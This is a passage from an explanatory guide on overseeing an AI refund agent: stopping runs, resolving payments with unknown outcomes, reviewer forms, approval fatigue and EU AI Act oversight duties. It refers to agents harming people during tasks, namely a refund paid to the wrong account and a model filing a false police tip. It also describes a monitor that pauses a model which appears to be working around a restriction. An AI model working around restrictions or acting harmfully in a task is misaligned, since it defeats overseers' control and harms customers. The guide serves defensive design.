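|---|---|---|
| Order look-up or policy check | An open claim | Start again |
| Request to the payment service, without a reply | A payment that may or may not happen | Find out before doing anything else |
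| Payment | A customer with unexplained money | Notify the customer |
| E-mail that promises a refund, sent too early | A promise without money | Pay, or correct the promise |

A stopped run can also leave less visible things behind. A sub-agent may still be working on its part of a wholesale return, and a tool may have queued an email to go out at six o'clock. The run may also still hold reserved budget, or have marked the claim as "in progress", so that no clerk picks it up. Refusing further model calls, as Control Room does, doesn't by itself stop a tool call that is already on its way. The shop's stop should therefore also block new tool calls at the gateway, cancel anything still queued, and tell sub-agents to stop.

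Letting a tool call that has already begun finish before the program closes the run often makes sense. If the program cuts the connection to the payment service after two seconds, the payment isn't cancelled, and the shop doesn't find out whether it went through. The exception is a call that does more harm the longer it runs, such as one deleting records.

The program should write a hand-over note when it stops a run. The note lists completed actions with their references in the systems of record, actions in progress, and actions not yet started. Ordinary code can produce the note from the log, and a note produced this way is more reliable than the agent's own summary.

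### A payment with an unknown outcome

Sofia has returned a desk chair for €140, and the shop has opened claim RC-702. Because the model provider is slow that day, the program doesn't send the refund request to the payment service until 4 minutes and 50 seconds into the run. Ten seconds later, the run reaches its five-minute limit and the program ends it before the payment service has replied.

The request may have been lost on the way, or the service may have refused it, or accepted it but not yet paid. The shop's log doesn't show which of these happened, so the program records the outcome as "unknown" and blocks further payments for RC-702. The block has to apply to people as well as agents. Otherwise, if Sofia phones to ask about her money, Dana may pay her by hand, and Sofia could be paid twice.

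The payments clerk then searches the payment ledger for the request key, the label that stays the same when a program repeats a request. Searching by customer and amount is less reliable, because Sofia may have returned two chairs at €140 each. The clerk's next step depends on what the ledger and the payment service show.

| Finding | What the shop knows | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger has a refund under this key | The service accepted the request | Don't pay again; notify Sofia, and check later that the money arrived |
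| The service reports that it refused the request | No money was sent | Correct the problem, then pay under a new key |
| Neither has an entry, but the service may still be processing | Nothing yet | Wait, and keep the block |
| Neither has an entry after the longest processing time | The request was probably lost | Send the same request again with the same key |
| The service has already deleted its old keys | A repetition could pay twice | Have the payment service confirm the outcome first |

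The fourth row is safe only because the key prevents a second payment if the original request was merely late.

In the Novak record, the key was 7f21-03, made from the run and the step. That works if the same run repeats its request, but if a new run takes over Sofia's claim, it will produce a different key, and the payment service will treat its request as a new refund. The shop can avoid this with a key made from the claim, such as RC-702-refund-1, which stays the same whichever run or clerk sends the request.

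Sometimes a second payment is correct, as it was after Lena's bank returned her first refund. The shop then needs a new key, RC-…-refund-2, or the service will return the number of the failed refund. The software should create that key only when the ledger contains a "refund returned" entry, because an agent that could create keys without this check could issue duplicate refunds.

Services also usually store keys only for a limited time. If a key expires after 24 hours and the claim waits for a clerk over the weekend, sending the same request on Monday may pay Sofia twice. A key also works only within one payment service, so it wouldn't prevent Dana from issuing a voucher for the same chair. The block on the claim guards against both duplicates.

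Checking timed-out refunds can cost much less than repeating them. Suppose the shop has 100 such timeouts a month, with an average refund of €60, and the service had already accepted 70 of the refunds. Repeating every request without a key would cost €4,200 in double payments. Checking all 100 would cost €400, at €4 per check as in the earlier examples. Most of the checking can be automated, leaving the clerk with the few payments that can't be explained from either system's records.

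### Reversing a payment

If the shop has paid twice, or has paid a stranger, it may be able to reverse the payment. A payment service can often cancel a refund that it has accepted but not yet sent to the bank. Once the money has reached Marek Novak's card, the shop needs a new transaction to get it back and may need Marek's agreement. He may not answer, or he may have spent the money. The shop may therefore recover more if it discovers a wrong refund sooner.

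A reversal can be a mistake. An agent that automatically reversed every payment to someone other than the claimant would also take money back from gift buyers who were entitled to the refund. The shop should require approval for reversals, even for amounts the agent may refund on its own. It should also record each reversal as a new event linked to the original payment. If the software deleted the original record instead, the log would no longer match the ledger.

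A sent e-mail can't be reversed at all. Maria received a message saying her money was on its way, and the shop can only send a correction, preferably with the correct refund.

### When a stopped run may resume

Before anyone resumes a run, they must know the outcome of every action that was in progress. The software should also reread anything that may have changed. While Sofia's claim was blocked, a clerk may have issued a voucher, the returns policy may have changed, or Dana may have lost her permission to request refunds. An approval given before the pause still counts only if the amount and payee are the same.

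Whether to continue from the saved state depends on why the run stopped. If the model provider was down for an hour, the agent can continue, because nothing in its history is wrong. In the Novak run, however, the history contains Marek's order as the answer to Maria's question, so the model will probably use it again. It is safer to start a new run from Maria's message and the facts a clerk has confirmed. The same applies if the history contains text from an attacker. Either way, the resumed work should count against the original budget, as it does with the bounded recovery pool in *Bounded Autonomy*.

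After a general halt, the shop shouldn't restart everything at once. OpenAI restarted gradually after a security incident in July 2026. It had paused model use in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited and secure way to execute code fairly soon, then reviewed each kind of work separately to decide whether it could resume. Some resumed under new controls, while others needed further changes. The shop could first let the agent read orders and draft replies, then let it pay small refunds while a clerk checks each one, and restore its usual limit after a few days without errors.

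To resume the agent, the shop needs at least a plausible cause for the signal and a test that would have failed before the repair. The signal's disappearance is not enough. If an engineer can't explain why forty account numbers didn't match, the mismatches may have stopped only because the agent has stopped looking up orders.

### What a reviewer needs to see

A pause is useful only if the person who receives the claim can decide it properly. Suppose the rules had held the Novak payment. A request that says "Refund €60 for a broken lamp, within policy. Approve?" contains no false statement, and almost anyone would approve it. A better one would look like this:

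```
DECISION     Pay 60.00 EUR to the card on order 51877?
HELD BECAUSE claimant and owner of the order differ
CLAIMANT     C-1042, Maria Novak          (help desk)
PAYEE        C-2217, Marek Novak          (order database)
MESSAGE      "My new lamp arrived broken ..."   [open]
POLICY       30 days; order is 9 days old (policy store)
DONE SO FAR  order look-up, policy check; no money sent
IF REFUSED   agent asks Maria for her order number
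ANSWER BY    14:15; until then the payment stays on hold
```

The two names are next to each other, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for the discrepancy. Every fact comes from a system of record named in the request, not from the agent. The reviewer can open Maria's message if the summary isn't enough. The reviewer can also see what will happen after a refusal, which matters because people hesitate to refuse when they think it will leave the customer with nothing.

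People can decide very quickly when a case is well prepared. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at a software service at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. An agent investigated and, in 13 minutes and 35 seconds, produced a diagnosis, the competing explanations it had ruled out and a recommended action. The engineer on duty read this, made a decision and typed one sentence.

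This is one incident, reported by the team that built the agent. The engineer relied on a brief written by the agent, so if the agent had overlooked an explanation, the engineer could not have learned of it from the brief. This problem is hard to avoid in a diagnosis, but the refund form avoids it because a refund depends on a few facts that ordinary code can look up.

### Which actions need approval in advance

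Approval in advance makes most sense when an action is hard to undo, exceeds the agent's own authority or involves a lot of money. Most tool calls meet none of these conditions. For Somarouthu's agent, 96.9% of calls only read data, so the team can focus controls on the remaining 3.1%. Separating out read-only calls helps less with the refund agent, because two of the four tool calls in a normal run change something outside the agent.

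For payments, the shop can again compare the cost of a review with the expected loss. At €4 per review, having someone check a flagged refund before paying it is worthwhile above €93. If the shop knows only that one run in 1,000 is bad, the threshold is €4,000. Both figures assume that reviewers catch every mistake and that the shop can't recover any money later. If it usually recovers half, both thresholds double.

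The comparison leaves out harms that don't appear in the ledger. A wrong refund reveals little about Maria, but e-mailing her complaint to Marek would reveal something private, and no later payment makes up for that. The shop may also require approval, whatever the expected loss, because a rule or contract requires a named person to be responsible.

### The workload of reviewers

The detector described earlier raises about 209 alarms a day, of which only 9 are true. At six minutes each, reviewing them takes about 21 hours, which would occupy three and a half people for six hours each. One person working six hours a day could review 60 alarms, leaving 149 unanswered every day.

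The next table compares this with other ways to use people's time, assuming that each review takes six minutes and that reviewers recognise every bad run they see.

| What people review | Reviews a day | Hours a day | Bad runs among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every refund before payment | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Every alarm from the detector | 209 | 21 | 9 |
| Alarms that also fail an independent second check | 18 | 1.8 | 8 |
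| A random 1% of runs | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |

Reviewing every refund would take about 167 people and find one more bad run than the alarms do. The second check reduces the work by more than nine tenths but loses one true alarm a day. Random reviews are a poor way to find rare mistakes, since they would find one about every ten days. They are still worth doing on a smaller scale because they can uncover a common fault that no detector is designed to catch.

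Staff can meet the time limits in the rule table only if their workload is manageable. If one person receives 209 held payments a day, most will miss their deadline and go to managers, who won't be able to handle them either. The shop should then improve the check or raise the threshold. Letting unanswered payments go through would clear the queue but make the rule pointless.

### Approval fatigue and over-reliance

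The table assumes that reviewers recognise every bad run, which is too optimistic. Suppose a clerk has to review every refund and about 1 in 1,000 is wrong. She can approve them all unread and be right 99.9% of the time, so her colleagues won't notice that she has stopped paying attention, and her accuracy rate won't show it.

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls this problem approval fatigue and reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may well deserve approval, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure attention, the shop needs requests that reviewers should refuse. Each week it could add a few invented claims with mismatched account numbers to their queue, without connecting them to real money, and count how many the reviewers approve.

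*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment, in which 44 doctors trained in using AI received six written cases with recommendations from a language model. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who received correct recommendations, so training alone didn't protect them. Written cases differ from refund claims, and a study of 44 people can't give a precise estimate, but it shows that competent people can follow a confident wrong answer.

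Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise agents in real use. New users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is the agent's work between two user messages). Experienced users seem to have moved from approving single actions to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

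These data don't show that the experienced users supervised better. People who keep using a coding agent may differ from those who give up, and an interruption may only mean that the user has changed her mind. Programmers also watch work they understand and can usually undo. A clerk with 200 refund runs going at once can't watch them this way, and a payment goes through before she could interrupt it.

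### Approving everything or intervening selectively

The best argument for having a person approve every payment is that nobody needs to have foreseen the fault. A selective rule holds only the payments that trigger a signal, and the Novak refund triggered none until the shop began comparing account numbers. Similarly, in the case of the false police tip, the instructions listed several forbidden actions but not the harmful one. A person who had to approve each form submission would probably have noticed that the model hadn't witnessed anything.

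Universal approval also makes it clear who is responsible and gives the shop confirmed examples of good and bad runs. It suits an agent that takes few actions, each with serious consequences. For example, an agent that wires supplier payments twice a day should wait for approval each time.

But approval becomes less useful as the number of requests grows. The clerk who has seen 999 correct refunds is less likely to notice the next wrong one, particularly if the form shows her only what the agent wrote. Reviewing every request also leaves less time for the 18 cases that need it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* concludes that requiring people to approve every action creates friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people should instead be able to intervene when it matters.

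Software can do much of the monitoring. OpenAI describes a monitor that follows a long session as a whole and can pause it when the model appears to be working around a restriction. The user then inspects the recorded actions and can let the session continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring of research runs uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. Even at that rate, monitoring would cost the shop far less than 1,000 hours of staff time a day.

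For a refund agent, selective intervention is the better choice, but only after a period of full approval. If the shop starts with 50 claims a day, approving them all takes five hours and teaches the staff which mistakes the agent makes. They can then add checks for those mistakes at the gateway. As the number of claims grows, people should approve only the refunds that the rules hold and a small random sample of the rest. After changing the model or prompt, the shop can return to full approval for a few days.

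### Oversight and suspension under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, these people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

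The Article doesn't require a person to approve every action, but for remote biometric identification it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The words "safe state" matter for agents because a button that ends a run in the middle of a payment may not leave the system in one.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clerk who is not allowed to refuse a payment would lack that authority. Under Article 26(5), the deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. If it identifies a serious incident,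 it must immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Like the logging duties, these apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in regulated products. If the shop had to suspend an agent that screens job applicants, it would need people who can take over the cases of applicants already rejected and those still waiting.
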